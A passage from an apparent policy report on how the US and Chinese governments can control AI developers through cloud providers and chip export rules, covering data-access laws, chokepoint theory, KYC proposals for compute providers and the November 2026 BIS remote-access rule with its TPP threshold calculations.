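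The origin of the chips extends American authority even further. Every AI project whose GPU type Richardson and colleagues could identify used an American design. American companies had some role, such as operator, owner, funder or supplier, in 93% of AI projects by value. The researchers therefore rank export controls on chips as the American government's most far-reaching way to influence AI abroad, with authority over operators probably second. They expect authority over operators to become more important if other countries learn to make competitive chips without American technology.

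### Orders for data and orders to stop a service

European debates about American clouds have focused on two laws that give the American government access to data. One is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains that it allows American authorities to demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad. Microsoft's president in France told the Assemblée nationale that a request for the content of customers' files needs a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a specific serious crime.

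Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) concerns intelligence, not criminal investigations. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and requires American communications companies to help. The agencies do not need a separate warrant for each target, because a special court approves their general procedures in advance.

The French Senate asked Microsoft about such laws in June 2025, during an inquiry into public procurement. Anton Carniaux, then the company's director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

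According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux also said that Microsoft examines each request and can refuse those that are formally unfounded, but has to comply with valid ones. The company would want to tell the customer about a request, but would first have to ask the American authorities for permission.

In 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of the Assemblée nationale's inquiry, asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon whether they would have to hand over data once a judge had approved the request and every appeal had failed. Google's witness answered that the company obeys judges, whether German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French. The witnesses from Microsoft and Amazon did not give a direct yes or no, which Chatelain took as a yes.

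Microsoft said that it had never disclosed data from a European public administration and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Amazon said that no request, secret or otherwise, had led it to give the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google said that American law allowed it to publish only broad ranges for FISA requests. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, doubted that Microsoft and Amazon could count secret requests so precisely. Even if the companies' figures are complete, they show only that disclosures have been rare so far.

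Both laws concern only access to data, so neither lets the American government switch off a cloud service. To do that, the government would need a different legal basis, such as export controls or sanctions.

The two laws still support part of the argument about dependence. The CLOUD Act shows that the United States claims legal authority over American companies' foreign data centres, as the second premise requires.

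Amazon's witness argued that a company can hand over only data it can technically access, and that the design of Amazon's servers prevents its staff from reading customers' data. That design would not protect customers from being cut off.

Aurélien Taché, a member of the Assemblée nationale, asked the cloud companies how they would respond if the American administration ordered them to use a "kill switch" to cut off service. Amazon's witness promised that the company would do everything it could to keep the service running, and said that the situation had never arisen. Microsoft's president in France thought such an order extremely unlikely, and said that using a kill switch would be suicidal for a company with so much invested in Europe. Google promised to give customers access to its code, so that those with enough engineers could try to keep their services running. The companies discussed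 how likely a cut-off is and how they would prepare for one, but none of the three argued that American law rules it out.

### Chinese law and Chinese clouds abroad

China can likewise regulate its cloud companies, such as Alibaba and Huawei, as its nationals, including what they do in other countries. Richardson and colleagues note that China, like the United States, has passed laws that require its companies to comply with government requests for data wherever the data is stored. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work.

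These are powers over data, so they do not by themselves allow a cut-off. China's Export Control Law of 2020 is a more likely basis for one, because it covers technology and services as well as goods. The government might first have to bring rented computing under export control, but a Chinese cloud company ordered to cut off a customer would find it hard to refuse. Microsoft told the French inquiry that it had successfully challenged a FISA order in an American federal court, but a Chinese company would have much less chance of winning a case against its own government.

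China's authority over operators covers less capacity abroad than that of the United States. In the data collected by Richardson and colleagues, Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by value, in eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies. Their foreign projects were mostly in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators. The team thinks it probably underestimated the presence of Chinese companies, because public information about them is scarce.

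The global shares may not matter much to an individual customer. A developer in Zambia that rents all its computing from a Chinese cloud is exposed to Chinese law, just as the French developer is exposed to American law. If the Chinese cloud uses Nvidia chips, the Zambian developer may be exposed to American law as well.

### Four data centres

The table shows how the legal ties apply to four examples, assuming that the French-owned cloud is in France and serves French customers, and that the data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf serve local customers.

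| Data centre | State where it is located | Operator's state | State with authority through the chips | Customer's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The French developer's cluster in Frankfurt | Germany | United States | United States | France |
| A French-owned cloud with Nvidia chips | France | France | United States | France |
| Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, with Nvidia chips | Malaysia | China | United States | Malaysia |
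| An American company's data centre in the Gulf | Gulf state | United States | United States | Gulf state |

The second premise holds for the French developer's cluster in Frankfurt. The American government has authority over the operator and the chips, and it can enforce an order through the operator's parent company. Germany has authority too, but that does not remove the American government's. Moving the account to the hyperscaler's Paris region would replace German authority with French authority and leave American authority unchanged.

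Renting from a French company in France would remove the most direct American tie, because the American government could not simply order the provider's parent company to close the account. It could still restrict the provider's supply of new Nvidia chips, which would hurt most when the developer needed to expand or replace its machines. If the provider also did business in the United States, the government could threaten that business too.

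**Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia.** A Malaysian start-up that rents Nvidia chips from Alibaba depends on the decisions of three governments. Malaysia controls the site, and China can give orders to Alibaba's parent company. The United States has become more important since November 2026, when BIS (2026) issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule extended licence requirements to five countries, including Malaysia. Alibaba, which has its headquarters in China, cannot use the exclusion for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American hyperscaler in Malaysia could therefore receive new accelerators more easily than Alibaba.

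The start-up could lose access to newer chips because of its cloud operator rather than its own nationality, even though the American government had no objection to the start-up itself.

The American government has authority over the operator of an American company's data centre in the Gulf and also controls the supply of chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in one of the country groups for which advanced chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster mention the exclusion for American buyers only in connection with the five added countries, so an American company may need a licence even to equip its own data centre in the Gulf.

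The host government has physical control of the data centre. It could cut off the electricity or seize the building, and the United States would have little direct means of stopping it. But seizing the building would not give the host government the operator's engineers, software updates or customer accounts, so it might struggle to keep the service running. Either government could interrupt service to a local developer that rents capacity there, and the developer would probably need the cooperation of both to keep it.

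## What a regulatory chokepoint is and whether governments should use one

A legal tie lets a government give orders to a cloud company, but those orders can govern AI developers only if the developers have few other providers to choose from. A regulatory chokepoint is a point that many users must pass through and few companies control, so a state can govern the users by giving orders to the companies. Governments make banks check their customers, for example, because money launderers usually need an account eventually, and supervising banks is easier than finding launderers.

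People who warn about dependence on American clouds think it is dangerous that cloud computing is a chokepoint. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI agree that it is a chokepoint but want governments to use it.

### Hubs and the states with authority over them

Most of the theory about chokepoints comes from political science. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks tend to develop a few hubs, and that a state with authority over the hubs can use them to coerce others.

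A hub is a member of a network with far more connections than most. Newcomers prefer to connect to well-connected members, and some services become more useful as more people join, so an early lead tends to grow. Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founding banks wanted faster and more secure messages and did not set out to build a tool for governments.

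To exploit a hub, a state needs authority over it, either because the hub is on its territory or because its law applies there. It also needs domestic institutions that can use this authority, such as a law that lets it issue orders and an agency that enforces them. The state can then watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In cloud computing, the panopticon effect would be access to customers' data, and the chokepoint effect would be cutting customers off from the service.

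A state may be able to watch a network without being able to deny others access to it. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could do both with financial messages, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch traffic without its allies' help, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. The CLOUD Act likewise gives the American government access to data but no power to order providers to cut off service.

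Cloud computing fits the theory only partly. Farrell and Newman doubt that the theory applies to commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network. A bank that left SWIFT would lose its connection to the banks that stayed, but a developer gains little from other developers' use of the same cloud and can leave without them. There are few large clouds mainly because chips and data centres are expensive, and that expense may be enough to keep those clouds in place. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, expects technologies that need massive fixed investments to be harder to displace than others.

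Whether a cloud is a chokepoint also depends on how much computing the customer needs, since a laboratory that uses hundreds of thousands of accelerators has far fewer alternatives than the French developer.

### Market power, breakdowns and shortages

A developer can lose access to computing, or pay too much for it, without any government using a chokepoint.

A company with market power can dictate terms because its customers have few alternatives. In the 1990s SWIFT, without being asked to by any state, refused to connect La Poste, the French postal operator, saying it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network, according to Farrell and Newman. More institutions then joined and came to depend on it. The remedy for SWIFT's market power made SWIFT a more effective chokepoint, which is a reason to be cautious about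 treating competition policy as a cure for dependence on one state's law.

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that relies on it. In 2008, as Farrell and Newman recount, a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near Egypt, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia went offline. The outage affected users indiscriminately and ended when the cables were repaired. A cloud customer can protect itself against such accidents by keeping a backup in another of its provider's regions. But the backup would be useless if a government ordered the provider to close the customer's account, because the order would apply in every region.

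A temporary shortage raises prices or creates queues until supply catches up, as when H100 rents rose 22% in the late summer of 2026. That increase affected developers regardless of nationality, whereas a government using a chokepoint can choose whom to exclude. A shortage makes a cut-off more damaging, because the excluded developer has to look for replacement machines when few are free.

### Why computing power suits the role

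*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through computing power because they can detect, withhold and count it, and because only a few companies supply it.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, because anyone who has one can copy it for almost nothing.

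Counting takes some arithmetic. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, explain how a provider can estimate a customer's computing from its billing records. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer had them and the share of peak speed that the work probably achieved. Suppose the French developer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Its 2,000 H100s can each perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and Heim and colleagues use 34% as a plausible rate of utilisation:

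2,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.34 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

That is just above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But if the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and the total falls to about 5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, because it charges for them. It has to estimate the rest or measure it on the machines, so it can easily identify a large customer but may struggle to tell whether that customer has crossed a legal threshold.

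### What a cloud provider can see and do

Providers already collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses for billing and to prevent fraud, but customers can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate, as banks do with high-risk clients, the few customers that rent enough computing power to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This would include trying to find out who ultimately owns the company.

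A provider can also set limits. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. The paper notes that customers who want thousands of GPUs usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider hears about the largest jobs in advance. The provider can then refuse the order, reduce the number of machines or delay the work until the customer answers questions.

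Finally, a provider can suspend the account. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, and providers already do it to customers who break their rules. Even when a customer rents whole machines and runs all the software on them, the provider controls the network. The American hyperscaler can therefore cut off the French developer, so the technical part of the third premise holds.

Providers know much less about what their customers are doing. They normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, and they cannot easily verify the customer's stated purpose. They can make an informed guess about the type of job, because a large training run tends to keep its accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI jobs from such signs with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves,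 on a few kinds of hardware. Even at that rate, a provider classifying 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, and each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the authorities.

Customers who disguise their work would be harder to classify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no systematic test of these methods against such customers. Disguise usually makes the computation less efficient, and the added cost could be considerable on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

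Even a perfect classifier would reveal only that a customer was training a model, and a model for designing medicines might look much like one for designing poisons. Some newer chips can keep a customer's code and data hidden even from the provider. The same hardware might one day let customers prove facts about their work, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say these techniques still need to be validated in real use.

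A cloud provider can easily cut off a named company, because it only has to find the company's account. It usually lacks the information to stop dangerous projects while leaving harmless ones alone. Control over cloud providers is therefore more useful to a government that wants to punish a particular developer than to one that wants to regulate AI carefully.

### Orders aimed at chips, clouds and models

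A government can restrict AI by controlling chip sales, access to cloud services or access to finished models. These controls affect a developer very differently, though news reports often treat them as interchangeable.

| | Chips | Cloud services | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical order | Suppliers must stop selling to certain buyers | The provider must limit or close an account | The developer must withhold a model from certain users |
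| Speed | Slow, because existing chips keep working | Fast, once the provider disables the account | Fast if the developer runs the model on its own servers |
| Reversibility | Sales can resume, but nobody can call back exported chips | The provider can reopen the account | The developer can restore access, but cannot take back published weights |
| Machines already installed | Usually keep running | The customer loses those it rents from that provider | Keep running, and can run other models |

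A ban on selling chips to the French developer's hyperscaler would hurt the developer only when it needed newer or additional machines. An order to the hyperscaler to close the developer's account could cut off access to the whole cluster within hours. An order against an American model would affect the developer only as a user of that model. Engineers who rely on it to write code would have to find another, but the developer's own model would stay online.

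Egan and Heim prefer cloud controls to chip controls because cloud controls are more precise. After a chip has left the country, the exporter cannot get it back or control how it is used. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any point, or let it use a few accelerators but not thousands. But cloud controls do not reach a developer that owns its machines, and reopening an account does not bring back users who left while it was closed.

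Engineers have proposed chips that would count their own operations and stop when a licence ran out, which would give chip controls more power over machines already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Until then, cloud providers offer governments the most practical way to stop work on machines already running.

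### The case for governing through providers

When Egan and Heim made their proposal, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. They wanted the American government to require know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which cloud providers establish who their customers are and who owns them. The checks would apply only above a threshold of total computing, initially about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. Providers would report high-risk customers and refuse those the law excluded. The American government has since proposed or adopted several rules on rented computing.

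Egan and Heim also describe what happened when banks had to make similar reports. For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators hardly enforced the requirement, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring.

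Heim and colleagues go further and want cloud providers to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what developers tell regulators, and act against developers that break the rules. Otherwise, governments have to rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the more radical proposal that states build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Controls on computing would be an important part of it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. Readers who think extinction unlikely may still want governments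 to be able to stop a reckless project, but they will accept fewer drawbacks to make that possible.

The proposals that rely on cloud providers assume that the most capable models need a lot of computing, that developers must get it from a few suppliers, that these suppliers can check on developers without reading their files, and that governments will use the resulting power well.

### Cheaper training and open-weight models

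*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) questions the link between large training runs and capable models. Laws in Europe and the United States chose which models to supervise by the size of their training runs, just as developers were turning to another method, in which a finished model reasons for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ training operations but might require only 10²⁴ if the model could make many attempts at each problem. The training run would then be far below the European threshold.

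This is a serious problem for rules with a training threshold but a weaker objection to regulation through cloud providers, because longer reasoning also runs on accelerators. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which does not suggest that leading developers need less computing. Providers could meter inference too, although checking millions of small requests from many users is much harder than checking one customer that has booked thousands of GPUs for three months.

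Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are harder to regulate through cloud providers. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software can run compressed versions on ordinary computers. A cloud provider cannot stop people from running models this way. Gomes argues that restrictions may reduce safety by driving users to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation.

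But somebody has to train an open-weight model before anyone can download it, and Gomes accepts that the computing for advanced training remains concentrated. A government could therefore act through a provider before the model's release, but not afterwards. Open-weight models also offer the French developer only limited protection against a cut-off, because it could run one on whatever machines it had left but could not train its own next model on them.

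### Moving to other suppliers

Heim and colleagues warn that rules made by one country alone could push cloud customers, including the most dangerous ones, towards countries with less supervision. They would like an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also consider denying advanced chips to countries that refuse to take part, which would work only as long as the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips.

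A developer could also stay below the threshold by dividing a training run among several providers, as bank customers do when they split up their deposits. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread its next model over more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies have that much capacity. This argument is persuasive for the largest models, but it will become less so if engineers get better at training across distant data centres, which Ansari counts among the main threats to this kind of regulation. Providers could catch more of these customers by sharing information, but American competition law may restrict what they can tell each other.

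Some of the most important developers do not need an outside provider. Google trains its models on its own accelerators, so the company that should report a violation may be the one that committed it. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator in such cases. Both are ordinary regulation of the developer, without the advantage of an independent intermediary.

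Overusing a chokepoint can also weaken it in the longer term because, as Drezner warns, it gives others a reason to build alternatives. China withheld exports of rare earths (metals used in electronics) during a dispute with Japan in 2010, which in the long term weakened its ability to do so again. Cloud customers do not seem to be leaving yet, since the three leading American providers' share of revenue has stayed at just over 60% for years. But that figure includes much ordinary business computing, so it could hide the departure of a small group of worried AI developers.

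Regulation may leave AI developers with even fewer cloud providers to choose from. Financial companies spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on compliance with rules against financial crime in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. They expect much lower costs for cloud companies, because only a few very large customers would need checks. Heim and colleagues still worry that new requirements would keep smaller providers out of the market.

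### Privacy

Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by limiting what providers would examine. Providers would start with billing records and technical measurements that they mostly collect already, and would check only companies running very large computing jobs. European data protection law mainly covers information about individuals, so records of a company's GPU use raise fewer legal problems. Providers could keep most of the records private and report only customers they had good reason to suspect.

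This works fairly well for training. The government would learn nothing about the French developer's users from the number of hours the developer rented its cluster. It would learn something about the developer's plans, which the hyperscaler, who may be a competitor, already knows. Sastry and colleagues point out that spies would then have a reason to target the regulator's files.

Ansari observes in *Beyond Training* that checking individual requests to a model affects users' privacy far more directly than checking a training run, because the requests may contain medical questions, legal problems or trade secrets. If governments respond to longer reasoning by extending supervision from training to inference, as Ansari thinks they must, they will lose much of the privacy protection that made the original proposals attractive.

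Foreign customers may also doubt that the American government would seek only billing records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 it used its foreign intelligence powers to gain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A government can already demand such data without a KYC scheme, but a new duty to collect and verify information would increase the amount of data it could demand.

### Abuse of state power

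A government that can order a provider to stop a dangerous project can also order it to stop a harmless one, perhaps to help its own companies, pressure another country in a trade dispute, or silence a critic. The precision that Egan and Heim see as an advantage makes such misuse easier. A ban on chip exports hurts many buyers, some of whom will protest, but a cloud order can single out one developer and leave its competitors alone.

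Heim and colleagues recognise the danger of government overreach and recommend formal rules about when a developer may lose access to computing, a clear division of responsibility between governments and providers, and an appeals process. They also note that the American government's broadest powers over foreign customers depend on the president declaring a national emergency, so a permanent scheme would require the emergency to continue indefinitely. Congress could solve that by passing new legislation.

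These safeguards may not help much in practice. A live AI service can lose its users within days, while an appeal may take months. A foreign developer also has little political influence over the legislators who write the rules. The government can do serious damage even without acting in bad faith. According to Drezner, American measures under the first Trump administration threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which officials had neither expected nor intended.

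Barnett and Scher, who want far stronger controls than most, also see a risk that the world could get stuck with a harmful regime. They compare several possible futures and rate this risk as medium if countries together build the means to halt AI, and as high if the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development by itself.

Heim and colleagues suggest sharing the power by having American providers report on a customer in an allied country to that country's own government. French officials, not American ones, would then receive the reports on the French developer. That would address some of the worries about surveillance but do less about the risk of a cut-off, because the hyperscaler would still be an American company and have to obey a lawful American order to close the account. To remove that risk, the United States would have to give up the power to issue such an order on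 its own, which is not part of the proposal.

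## US rules on renting computing power to foreign customers

An American hyperscaler can close a foreign developer's account within hours, but the government needs a legal basis to order it to do so. BIS uses export controls to decide who may buy advanced chips, but until November 2026 these controls hardly affected renting. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country and use it over the internet.

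### Why renting was not exporting

Most controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply when an item moves to another country or user. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how its regulations apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein.

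When a customer rents a server, the customer sends in code and data and gets results back, but the server stays where it is, so the provider exports nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly took the view that a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

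In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power of Chinese companies. The controls stopped these companies from buying the chips but still let them rent the same chips, even from an American provider. This distinction mattered because a developer can run the same computations on a rented chip as on one it owns.

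In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a company might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained exempt.

### Identity checks for foreign customers

The American government first tried to regulate rented computing because hackers were renting American servers under false names. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

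The order also provided for "special measures". If hackers were abusing American cloud services, the department could forbid or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons or by customers in particular countries, even if no chips were exported. This is the most important part of the order for the argument about dependence, because it would let the government directly tell a provider to close an account.

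A rule proposed by the Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they were based on an order Trump issued in 2021.

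The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and no final version appears to have followed. Without one, American cloud providers have no general duty to run KYC checks on foreign customers, and the government has no working procedure for special measures.

### Chip rules that came close to renting

Meanwhile, BIS kept changing its chip rules. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies, including France and Germany, could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. More than 120 countries in between faced national limits (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

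The AI Diffusion Rule also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A foreign customer that trained such a model on rented machines in the United States might have needed a licence to transfer the weights to its own country. But BIS never enforced the rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would not do so.

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China. The new policy (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is within both limits, while the newer Nvidia B200 is too powerful. As a condition of a licence, the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and applicants must list certain remote users. BIS will still normally refuse a licence to send the same chips to China from a third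 country.

The January rule made remote users a factor in licensing decisions, but only for chips that already needed a licence. A data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company did not have to provide a list of remote users.

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the same part of the regulations, so the decision not to enforce it made it unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

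In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS said that the licence requirement did apply. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have used the gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. The guidance also said that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they were already using if they otherwise followed the regulations.

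### The rule of November 2026

BIS addressed renting computing power to foreign customers in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule was made public on November 16 and took effect on November 19, and companies can comment until January 19, 2027. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in line with a recent executive order.

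BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know two things about the data centre that will use them:

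- It will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China.
- The amount will be significant, which means more than 12 million units of TPP.

BIS will consider each application on its merits. The word "indirectly" matters because cloud capacity often passes through several companies. If a Chinese developer rents from a Singapore reseller that rents from a neocloud, the neocloud's chips could still need a licence.

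Press reports have blurred who and what the rule covers. The arms-embargo list determines which customers count, and their data centre could be in Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur, but the summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers to data centres in arms-embargoed nations. BIS had no general restriction on remote access, although Gayed describes it as having "narrowed" its restrictions.

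The licence still covers the chips, but BIS uses its authority over them to restrict a cloud service by limiting what their owner may rent out. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is now an export. Wiley Rein therefore concludes that the rule greatly narrows the 2009 position without completely overturning it.

This approach seems to leave a large gap. If an American company buys chips in California and installs them in Virginia, nobody exports them, so the new section does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting them there. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". However, a Chinese developer might well hesitate to train its best model in the United States.

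### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, this covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer such awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller that never asks who the data centre's customers are could therefore meet this definition.

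The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This goes further than the licence test, which depends on where the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are. If a Chinese fund owned 10% of the French developer, the developer would still be French under § 744.24, but the hyperscaler would have good reason to ask about the fund. The rule therefore requires KYC checks from some providers, at data centres that use controlled chips, which the 2024 proposal had failed to do.

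A company cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) normally do not cover foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exception does not apply here. A server assembled in Europe around Nvidia chips needs the same licence as the chips themselves.

The licence requirement also applies to chips that Chinese customers will not use, if the chips are destined for a data centre that provides those customers with significant computing power. If the hyperscaler rented 1,000 H100s in its Frankfurt data centre to a Chinese company, then on a natural reading it would need a licence to install new chips anywhere in that data centre, including chips meant for the French developer. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing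 that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Many operators may decide that separation is too much trouble. A provider can avoid the licence requirement by keeping its Chinese customers below the threshold or turning them away, so the rule may lead providers to cut off customers without a government order.

### How many chips make 12 million

A company calculates its aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of its individual chips. The EAR prescribe this method for licence applications, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, and § 744.24 presumably uses the same method.

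The figure for each chip needs some care, because manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which a chip can reach only if it skips over zeros in the data. The EAR use the "dense" speed, for calculations with no such shortcut. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 with sparsity, so the relevant figure is half of that, or 1,979 trillion:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

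12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A customer with 757 H100s is therefore just below the threshold, and one more H100 takes it over. The same calculation gives these results for other chips:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
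| Google TPU, seventh generation | 4,614 | 36,912 | 326 |

Renting 758 H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each costs about $18 million a year. Many well-funded start-ups could afford that, so the threshold is well below the scale of a frontier laboratory.

The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how long the customer uses it. Egan and Heim's proposal for KYC checks would have counted the total number of operations instead. A developer could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without its provider ever exceeding 12 million TPP. This would take about seven and a half months with 757 H100s running at 34% of their peak speed.

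A training run 50 times as large would take the same cluster about 31 years. The threshold should therefore keep Chinese companies from training the largest models in a single foreign data centre, while still allowing them to train smaller ones and serve a fair number of users.

### One customer or all of them

It is unclear whether a data centre should count its Chinese customers' computing power separately or together. If it rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, each has about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have 14.2 million.

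Wiley Rein describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each customer, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies", which suggests a combined total. The difference may come from the rule itself, because BIS explains that the new control applies to computing power provided to "an entity", then three sentences later that it applies to significant volumes provided to "companies".

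A combined count would burden large providers more. A hyperscaler with dozens of small Chinese customers could exceed 12 million TPP even if none of them could train anything dangerous. A separate count would be easier to evade, because a Chinese developer could rent through several seemingly unrelated companies. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious provider will probably add up the computing power of all its customers.

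According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" counted together. Linked sites pool their resources, spread work among themselves and copy data to one another, so that they operate "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, so the sites need not be close together.

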